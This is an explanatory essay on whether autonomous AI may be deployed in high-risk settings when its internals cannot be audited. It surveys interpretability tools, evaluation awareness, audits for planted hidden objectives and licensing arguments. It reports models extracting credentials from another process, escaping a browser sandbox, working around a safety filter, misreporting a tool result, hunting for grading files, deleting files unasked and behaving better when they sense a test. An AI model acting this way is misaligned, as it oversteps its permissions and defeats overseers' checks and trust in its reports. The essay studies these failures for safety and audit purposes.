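# Conditions for deploying autonomous AI in high-risk settings when its internal workings cannot be audited

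## The decision to deploy a system nobody can fully inspect

An autonomous AI system, or agent, chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no human approval of each one. For example, a system that reads incoming mail, decides which claims are valid, pays them and closes the files is autonomous, while a chatbot that drafts a reply for a clerk to read and send is not. Organisations are using autonomous systems in high-risk settings, where errors can seriously harm people's health, safety, livelihood or rights, or damage critical infrastructure. Such settings exist in medicine, finance, energy supply and defence, and also within AI companies, which run their own models internally, often before the public sees them.

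Someone, such as a regulator, a hospital board, a bank's risk committee or a ministry, has to decide whether to permit each of these uses and on what conditions. With most machinery, the person deciding can ask how it works and have an engineer check the answer. For example, an engineer can examine a drug-infusion pump and find the line of code that caps the dose. The kind of AI model that drives today's agents has no corresponding line, so neither the hospital that wants to use the model nor the company that made it can check it this way.

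The hospital still knows less about the model than the company does. The developer, which trains the model, knows what data went into it, which safety problems came up along the way and how it did on internal tests. The deployer, which puts the model to use in a particular setting and answers for that use, often learns only what the developer chooses to publish. The developer could close that gap by disclosing more, but it could not fully explain the model's internal workings, because it does not fully understand them either.

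### How a model comes to exist without anyone writing it

Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions. Developers instead train large AI models on examples, a process described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence prepared with guidance from over 100 experts. Each model is a neural network, made up of connected layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by brain cells. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, a computer feeds the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word missing, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

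During training, the network develops internal patterns that represent what was in the data. No programmer specifies these patterns. In an image model, the first layers might respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers to faces or objects. A second stage of training then refines the model, for instance by having people rate its outputs and rewarding the kind they prefer. Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer.

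At the end of training, developers have a file of billions or trillions of numbers and a set of abilities that nobody programmed by hand. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, borrows the researcher Chris Olah's description that people "grow" these systems more than they "build" them.

An AI system can be hard to inspect even when nothing about it is secret. Inspectors with white-box access can see the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. They can measure every quantity in the model, alter any of them and run the model again, but they do not know what the numbers mean. The network spreads information across many units at once, so it is hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour, and Bengio and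 colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output.

Developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of some of their models for anyone to download, but those models are still black boxes even to people who have the weights. Wider access lets more people study a model and makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw, but as Bengio and colleagues note, it does not guarantee that anyone will.

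### Inspecting, explaining and testing

Vendors and regulators use "explainable", "transparent" and "interpretable" loosely, and a decision-maker who doesn't distinguish between them can approve a system on evidence that isn't about its internal workings.

Interpretability means reading or altering a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its behaviour. The Federation of American Scientists memo compares it to an MRI scan, an analogy from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The analogy fits the field's goal better than its current techniques, which need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

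An explanation is a set of reasons for a decision, given to a user or an affected person, and it need not describe the model's actual computation. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan and produces the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. This may be fair and useful to the applicant, and may even be a sound reason for refusing the loan, but it is not evidence that the system reached its decision by comparing debts with income.

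Anyone can get an explanation from a language model by asking for one, but a fluent, orderly explanation can support a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues give an example adapted from real AI responses. A riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer is a coffee bean. One model answered "sugar cube" and justified it line by line, arguing that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee.

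Many newer models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is more informative than a justification produced afterwards, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. But it can be an unreliable guide to what the model is doing, and training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to produce misleading reasoning. A hospital told that "the system explains every recommendation" therefore knows something about the user interface, but still doesn't know whether anybody can inspect the computation.

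A behavioural test assesses a system by what it does and says, without looking at its internals. Examples include exam questions, simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. Most of the safety evidence that developers publish comes from such tests. They measure what the deployer cares about, but only in the cases somebody tried.

In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, with the coin always in the same place. When they then moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to that location had earned the same score as fetching the coin throughout training, so no test under the training conditions could have distinguished the two rules. Moving the coin revealed the difference, but someone had to think of that test. The hope is that interpretability would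 let an inspector see which rule the agent had learned without having to guess in advance which test would reveal it.

### Why autonomy makes this harder

When a model only gives advice, a competent person can check its output before it leads to harm. An agent acts without waiting for that check. Bengio and colleagues list autonomy as a separate reliability risk because people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure does damage.

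Having a person approve each action can work, and some safety-critical uses depend on it, but often the actions come too fast to review. Even when there is time, human review is a weaker safeguard than it appears, since people tend to trust automated outputs more than they should. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. The participants were labelling data, which is very different from working in intensive care, but a tired reviewer with hundreds of approvals waiting has the same incentive to avoid extra effort.

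An AI agent can do very well on short tests and still fail often on long assignments, because the chance of an error grows with each step. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error spoils the job. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, that chance rises to about 90 percent, but for a job of 1,000 steps it falls back to about 37 percent. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic for many tasks.

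When several agents work together, one can pass its mistake to the next as if it were a fact, and agents that run on the same underlying model may all fail in the same way at the same time. This undermines the common safety argument that a second system will catch what the first one missed. Outsiders can also cause failures on purpose through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

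Some actions cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool. A user can discard a bad paragraph, but nobody can reliably take back an image after it has been shared or a dose after a patient has received it.

How bad a failure can get depends heavily on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach and what it has permission to do. The deployer can control much of this without understanding how the model works internally.

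### What official documents concede

Bengio and colleagues state flatly that "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains". This carries some weight because they make no policy recommendations and had a mandate originating with the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, as well as an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but they conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

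Tests before deployment can fail to show how a system will behave in use, a problem known as the "evaluation gap". In one medical study, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and errors such as unsafe medical advice became 10 to 30 percentage points more common while benchmark scores stayed about the same. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, has also become more common and can make behaviour in tests unrepresentative.

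Filters, monitoring and restrictions on what an agent can access all help, and they help more when layered, because one may catch what another misses. But they only partly protect the system. According to developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, prompt injection attacks succeeded less often over time but still succeeded at a fairly high rate when the attacker had ten attempts.

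The evidence in that review stops before December 2025, and its account of what agents can do is already out of date. Nothing suggests that the gap has closed since. In July 2026 the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI warned in its preliminary report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026).

The same worry appears in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, even though the plan mainly aims to remove regulation and speed up adoption. AGORA's archived text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls the inner workings of the most advanced systems "poorly understood" and acknowledges that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It adds that this can make a system's behaviour hard to predict, which can make advanced AI challenging to use in defence, national security or other "applications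 where lives are at stake". Breaking Defense, a military news outlet, added that unpredictability makes generative AI hard to trust even when the stakes are lower, and pointed to a similar warning in a Marine Corps field manual.

People on both sides can overstate the plan's wording, which calls such use "challenging" but does not forbid it. As a remedy, the plan proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. It also suggests that regulators explore the use of evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The passage contains no instruction for hospitals or ministries to wait for the results, and elsewhere the plan calls for a "try-first" culture and lists distrust of the technology among the reasons why healthcare adopts AI slowly. The plan's argument also assumes that a system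 nobody can explain cannot be predicted, which is not always true. A long record can make an unexplained system fairly predictable in conditions like those it has already met, but it helps much less when conditions change or the developer replaces the model.

The Federation of American Scientists memo reports that AI companies expect to need 5 to 10 years to understand model internals reliably, while some experts expect AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. It concludes that policymakers would then have to deploy powerful but opaque systems or slow down and fall behind. Both dates are forecasts, and 2027 is at the early end of the range. Anyone deciding on one particular use also has other options, since they can permit a narrow version of it, demand evidence, and keep the power to stop it.

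Those terms are easiest to work out by starting with what interpretability can show an auditor today, because requiring something that no developer can deliver amounts to a ban. The next question is whether readable internals should be a condition of deployment at all. Where they are not, or not yet, other conditions have to provide the assurance, beginning with the scope of the permitted use, which covers what the agent may access or change and which actions need a person's approval. Defining the use makes clear what to test. The developer or deployer can then present the results in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. Independent auditors, who neither work for the developer nor depend on it, can check the argument if they get the access they need. Approval is followed by monitoring and withdrawal triggers, which are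 conditions fixed in advance under which the deployer must restrict or stop the system. Medicine, aviation, road transport, finance and defence already apply versions of many of these requirements, and they offer precedents to borrow and some to avoid. All these conditions depend on enforcement, whether by a public authority that can refuse permission or by courts, insurers and large purchasers who can make carelessness expensive.

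## What interpretability can show an auditor today

Interpretability researchers can now detect many things inside a large model that never appear in its output, and can sometimes trace why it produced a particular output. They often can't fix the faults they find. Different methods support different kinds of claim, so an auditor has to know which method a developer used before relying on the result.

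### Reading what a model represents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and computes 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. Each list is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space.

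A probe is the simplest way to look for a concept. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a medical model distinguishes emergencies from routine messages. The auditor runs the model on a few hundred messages that doctors have labelled, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. A linear probe computes a score, s = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If high scores pick out the emergencies among messages the probe was not trained on, the model's activations contain that information in an easily extracted form. But the model may not use this information when it writes its answer. The probe may also have learned something else that differs between the two groups, such as the length or style of the messages.

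A contrastive vector applies the same idea but takes less work. Researchers run the model on prompts that involve a concept and on matched prompts that do not, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. Anthropic made one from a single pair of sentences, one describing an AI undergoing testing and the other an AI having a conversation. The further new activations point along this vector, the stronger the sign that the model represents its situation as a test.

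With both techniques, the auditor has to choose the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly remove this limitation. An SAE is a second, smaller neural network that learns to represent each list of activations as a combination of entries from a large dictionary, then rebuild the list from those entries. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many entries at once. This pushes the SAE towards entries, called features, that each correspond to something recognisable. Researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the passages that activate each one most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

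The auditor gets something like a searchable index of the concepts active in the model at each word. But the labels are interpretations, and a feature labeled "deception" may be active only because the input is a story about a liar.

Activation oracles describe a model's activations in sentences instead of labels. Anthropic made one for Claude Opus 4.6 by fine-tuning a copy of the model to take the activations at one token as input and describe what they represent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which reports how the company tested it, gives an example from a rhyme whose first line is about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Given only the activations at the line break, the oracle wrote that the next line would probably introduce a rabbit.

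Anthropic later renamed these tools activation verbalizers. They are the easiest of the methods to read, and probably also to trust too much. In the card for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain invented details. It counts a concept as solidly supported only if it appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens.

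### Tracing and changing a computation

In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so a reviewer who looked only at those features could have concluded that the model intended to lie.

Anthropic then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features in a computation contribute to later features and to the output. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's when it wrote its reply. The false report therefore seemed to start as a mix-up. After the model had written "491", however, deception features became active and the oracle described the response as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model had not written the number in order to deceive,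 but had noticed the discrepancy afterwards and carried on. An auditor investigating an incident would want this kind of detail, but it covers only one output, and another false report by the same model could have a different cause.

Steering tests whether a model's internal representation of a concept affects its behaviour. Researchers take a vector v for the concept, add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running (h becomes h + αv), and compare the new behaviour with the old. A negative α suppresses the concept. They should also try vectors for irrelevant concepts, because any large enough disturbance may change what a model does.

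A user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. While it did this, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When this feature was amplified, the model began refusing the task. The rate of credential searching fell from about 90 percent to almost zero, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary whose values are estimated from Anthropic's charts. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then tried ordinary methods instead of refusing. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. An operator who planned to make a model safer by turning down its "unsafe" features could easily misjudge the effect.

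Researchers can also compare a model before and after a stage of training by running both versions on the same material and inspecting the features whose activity changed most. In Claude Opus 4.6, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, as Anthropic intended, and the company saw nothing particularly concerning. The same comparison on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a large rise in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. The comparison gives an auditor a shortlist of changes to investigate, which is useful when a developer updates a model that a hospital or bank has already approved.

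### What Anthropic found before release in 2026

Anthropic mostly used these methods on Opus 4.6, released in February, to investigate odd behavior that other tests had found. One early version replied in Russian to an English message from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. An activation oracle detected Russian at the word "next" in the opening sentence, before the message mentioned vodka. In five such cases, each involving a different language, the model represented the language long before it switched. Anthropic also monitored features related to evaluation awareness during training. One class of these features was active for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 transcripts, which helped the company find the training tasks that looked like tests.

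By April, Anthropic was monitoring on a larger scale. For Mythos Preview, it chose a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and found SAE features for each. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out uninteresting ones, such as fiction about the concept, and staff read the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active as the model searched for the files that would determine its score. In another, the model found a way to run commands outside the browser it was supposed to use.

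The company also looked for causes of destructive actions, such as the model deleting files without being asked. It took real transcripts from internal use, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue them many times with different steering vectors. Vectors for calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. The changes were small, roughly 4 to 6 percentage points by the estimates in *Section 4b*, but they suggest that whether the model deliberates before acting matters a lot.

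Intent is harder to establish. In one session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then wrote a version that left a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as a legitimate way to do the job. Anthropic interprets the features as evidence that the model was getting around a check, but not that it represented doing so as wrong. That distinction could decide whether an auditor reports that a system knowingly broke a rule, and here it depends on how much weight to give each tool. Two months later, Anthropic reported more confidently that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

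For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic also tried starting from transcripts that other methods had flagged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an AI investigator that had access to the SAE features and other tools and looked for conflicts between a model's activations and its stated reasoning. In one case, a user asked the model to describe an image but had not attached one. The model made up a description, and its chain of thought never mentioned the problem, yet a "missing attachment" feature was active. A reviewer who read only the chain of thought would not have seen that the model had detected that the image was missing.

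A separate search covered tens of thousands of training episodes. An updated verbalizer translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each episode into text, and a classifier flagged translations that referred to a grader or a scoring rubric. In about 5 percent of episodes, the model appeared to represent a grader although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. Anthropic says that it doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise estimates, and that the true rate could be higher because it sampled so few tokens.

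White-box evidence was still secondary in Anthropic's decisions. In April, the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported some reassurance from such work on recent models but described the amount as "limited". The company also ran many of these analyses on earlier versions of the models, not the ones it released.

All of this also comes from one company examining its own products. OpenAI and Google publish system cards too, and *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares some of them with Anthropic's. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are but does not evaluate the models. A hospital buying from any developer should ask which white-box checks the developer ran and on which version of the model, since one company's practice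 is not evidence of another's.

### Suppressing the signal of being tested

If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how it would behave if it didn't. With white-box access, researchers can check this more directly by suppressing the model's internal signal of being tested and running the same tests again. Anthropic has done this with several models.

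Researchers used three contrastive vectors for Opus 4.8. The first came from the pair of sentences about testing and conversation. The second contrasted prompts in which someone is monitoring the model's outputs with prompts in which nobody is, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when watched with one that does not. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time at every layer, at a strength of 0.10, where 1.0 is the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer. For comparison, they steered with control vectors made from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

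They ran each version through 200 scenarios from Anthropic's automated audit, in which another AI model plays the user and makes up any tool results. The set contained somewhat more scenarios than usual in which the model tended to say it was being tested.

When any of the three vectors was suppressed, Opus 4.8 mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increases were in cooperating with misuse, deceiving users without being prompted to, leaving out important information, and giving answers that didn't match its reasoning. The model often identified a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it in its answer. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare.

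The control vectors pushed behaviour in the same direction as the real vectors, though less strongly, and one of them reduced talk of testing about as much. Steering also made the model's outputs worse in general, especially with the monitoring vector. Some of the extra misbehaviour may therefore come from damaging the model rather than from removing its awareness of the test. Anthropic concludes only that evaluation awareness "may modestly increase" honesty and thoroughness.

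Anthropic shows the sizes of these effects in charts. For the equivalent experiment on Mythos Preview, *Section 4b* reports scores for cooperation with misuse, where higher is worse, of about 1.55 under two of the vectors and about 1.2 under the controls. Overall misbehaviour scores rose to between 1.85 and 2.2. The Claude models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored about 2.3 to 2.5 without steering. By this measure, Mythos Preview with its test signal suppressed still behaved better than models already on the market.

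The earlier experiment on Opus 4.6 exposed another weakness. Anthropic tested whether the model would blackmail someone in a contrived scenario, and the rate stayed near zero even when steering had almost eliminated talk of being tested. But an oracle that read the model's activations still found unspoken awareness of the test in a fairly high share of the transcripts. Steering had suppressed mentions of the test more than recognition of it, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

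Recognising a test may also be part of how a model recognises misuse. Requests often look like tests because they are suspicious, so suppressing the model's recognition of tests could also suppress its recognition of misuse. If behaviour gets much worse when the test-recognition signal is weakened, the original test scores are still probably too high. If behaviour doesn't get much worse, the auditor needs evidence that the suppression worked.

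Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. In their system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts and linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of them, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the blogger cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

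A test that required no white-box access gives a rough idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often models cheated in an environment designed to tempt them, with and without a line in the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

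### Testing the methods themselves

To estimate how often these tools find a real problem, researchers sometimes train a model to pursue a hidden aim and ask people who don't know the aim to uncover it. They plant the aim because nobody knows in advance what problems an ordinary model has. In the best-known exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it, and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and they used SAEs, questioned the model and searched the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

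This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had several other advantages. Auditors who can find planted aims may also be unable to find aims that develop by accident. Anthropic expresses a similar reservation about its own work with deliberately misaligned models, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview.

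Finding a problem is also different from correcting it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four methods could correct a model that missed medical emergencies. The test used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of them described a hazard. Three physicians decided the correct label for each case.

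The researchers gave the cases to two models and searched the replies for keywords indicating an urgent warning. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 percent. Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can adjust, flagged 51, or 35 percent. But a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with a score of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues describe the 53-point difference between the probe's score and Qwen's flagging rate as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

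They then tried to close the gap by changing the activations. A useful correction has to catch the hazards the model missed without losing the ones it already caught.

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard-related concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
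| Setting hazard-related SAE features to their level in detected cases | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting layer 22 towards detected cases | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting layer 23 towards detected cases | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. Adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones, even though the model's design is supposed to make adjusting them meaningful. Changing the top 20 of the 3,695 SAE features associated with hazards had no effect on any answer. The best method, in the last row, needed strong steering and still left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five cases but made five correct ones wrong.

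The 53-point figure is much less reliable than these results. The probe's 98.2 percent is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case, while the 45 percent is the share of hazards flagged, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. The keyword search also missed many adequate warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. With a better search, Qwen's detection rate rises to 73 percent, which implies that around half of its 79 "missed" hazards were not misses. This also makes the correction rates harder to interpret.

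The mix of cases may also have raised the probe's score. Most of the hazards came from the physician and most of the harmless cases came from real patients, so a probe that only told the two sources apart would score about 83 percent. The actual probe may well have also detected medical danger, but the pooled score doesn't show how much.

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that results from two small models and one task aren't conclusive, and that a better SAE or further training might work where steering failed. They also suggest a more modest use of the probe, which could run alongside the model and send suspicious cases to a person without changing the model's answer. A deployer can measure such a monitor's hit rate and false alarms on its own cases, as it would with any other diagnostic test.

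Researchers also disagree about what their experiments show. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Lan and colleagues want the field to adopt a standard way of auditing experiments, which would let an outsider rely on a finding without repeating the experiment.

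### Which audit questions the methods can help answer

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out eight requirements for auditing a model's internals. They cover the whole process, starting with experts in the field where the model will be used. For a triage system, doctors would define the safety property, such as never treating signs of a stroke as routine. Technical auditors would then locate the circuits responsible, meaning the connected parts of the network that carry out this task, and validate that they do. Next they would explain the circuits in terms the doctors can assess and estimate how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. If they corrected a fault, they would verify that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

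According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight. They cannot locate circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot translate those circuits faithfully into a field's concepts with measured coverage. The second failure matters most to someone deciding whether to deploy a model. An attribution graph may correctly explain why a model recognised one stroke, but a hospital needs to know whether the same explanation holds for 95 percent of stroke patients or 40 percent. The results from Basu and colleagues suggest that verified correction is also a weak point.

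The methods are more useful for narrower questions. After an agent has done something harmful, an auditor can look for evidence of whether it misunderstood the situation or represented its action as forbidden. Auditors can check whether a model shows signs of recognising a test without saying so, and discount its test scores accordingly. They can find out which internal features changed most after an update. They can also search a large number of transcripts for suspicious features to decide which transcripts people should read. In each case, a positive finding gives the auditor something specific to follow up with ordinary tests.

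A negative finding is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden problem, and runs a search that would find it half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. With a search that would find the problem 95 percent of the time, it would fall to about 0.6 percent. The value of a clean result depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which nobody knows for problems that arise by accident in large models.

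Interpretability could miss harmful behaviour for several reasons. Anthropic's monitoring begins with a list of concepts, so it may miss a problem that nobody put on the list. Its SAEs for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each read a single layer, and its search for hidden reasoning about graders sampled 50 tokens from each episode. A harmful behaviour might also appear only in circumstances absent from the sampled transcripts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, lists as an unanswered question whether it is possible to verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

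An auditor who receives a clean white-box result should ask what the developer searched for, which version of the model it examined, and how often the same search found deliberately planted problems.

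## Whether readable internals should be a condition of deployment

White-box methods can uncover problems in a model, but they can't yet show that it has none. People who accept this still disagree about deployment. Some would withhold high-stakes autonomy until auditors can check a system's internals, while others would license a particular use based on other evidence. A compromise would permit deployment now, fund interpretability research and require inspection once the methods are ready.

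### The case for inspecting first

Hidden aims are the main reason to insist on inspection. If a model with a hidden aim recognises every test and behaves well in it, passing the tests does not distinguish that model from one without a hidden aim. An auditor who starts out believing there is a 2 percent chance of a hidden aim should then still put it at 2 percent after the model passes 10,000 tests.

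In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be of some use, but nobody would rely on it. Amodei expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

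Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, call internal transparency "a basic requirement" for building aligned systems. They argue that training on human ratings improves a model's outputs but can leave the process that produces them unsafe. They want developers to design models to be inspected from the start, with separable parts and a permanent record linking each decision to the circuits that produced it. A certifier could then repeat the same tests on every new version, and an insurer could examine the circuits that matter most for safety. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, which sets out the eight requirements that current methods only partly meet, also argues that behavioural testing alone cannot provide the guarantees regulators want.

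The argument is strongest against a model that recognises tests perfectly. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.92. A deceptive model that sometimes mistakes tests for real work will sometimes misbehave during them. If it misbehaves in one tempting test out of 100, and the tests are independent, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 of them. If it does pass them all, the auditor's suspicion falls from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. But newer models recognise tests better, so the true rate of misbehaviour in tests, which nobody knows, may be far lower than one in 100.

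Inspection has the same weakness, since its detection rate is also unknown. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes how to credibly claim that a model has no dangerous mechanisms as a "largely unsolved" problem, even when the model's weights are public. Auditors may also disagree with one another. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), an audit is worth commissioning because two auditors would reach the same conclusion, and findings about circuits do not meet that standard. Analysts have to make many choices, and different defensible choices lead to different conclusions.

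Sengupta and colleagues admit that important techniques do not yet scale to the largest models. They also warn of "explanation theater", compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny. A regulator who required inspection today would have to refuse almost everyone or accept some of these flawed accounts as evidence.

### Licensing a use on other evidence

Konrad and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Southern Denmark, agree that mechanistic evidence is useful. The "fallacy" in their title is treating it as the decisive condition for deployment. They consider inspection unnecessary where people can check a system's outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody limits the system's use, monitors it or is accountable for it. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor similarly rejects the idea that people cannot responsibly use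 or regulate a system they don't fully understand, calling it a "fallacy of inscrutability". Kapoor points out that some of the most effective safeguards, such as filters on a model's responses, don't require inspecting the model's internals.

European law is also closer to this view than the word "explainability" suggests. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies running agents are more likely to comply by reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than by presenting its chain of thought.

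One of Konrad and colleagues' two main arguments is that a model's abilities are uneven across tasks that look alike. In a field experiment with management consultants, AI improved speed and quality on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Other researchers found that models could recognise letters but not reliably count them. These examples involve older models, and newer ones may have overcome these particular weaknesses. The argument still holds if some weaknesses of this kind remain in places that are hard to predict. In that case, it makes little sense to approve or ban a model for all of medicine, and a hospital should instead seek approval for one defined use.

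That is a good reason to license uses instead of models, but not to leave out inspection. A regulator could also require auditors to inspect the circuits involved in one defined use. The case against requiring inspection has to come from the other argument, about how societies already license experts.

A medical board does not need a theory of a surgeon's cognition. It relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of outcomes, malpractice claims and the power to withdraw a licence. The exams may cover how a disease works, but nobody examines the neural process behind each decision. Konrad and colleagues conclude that requiring a mechanism-level account of AI is a different standard from the one applied to experts, not a stricter version of it. They add that access to the parts may not bring understanding anyway, citing Jonas and Kording's 2017 paper, *Could a neuroscientist understand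 a microprocessor?*

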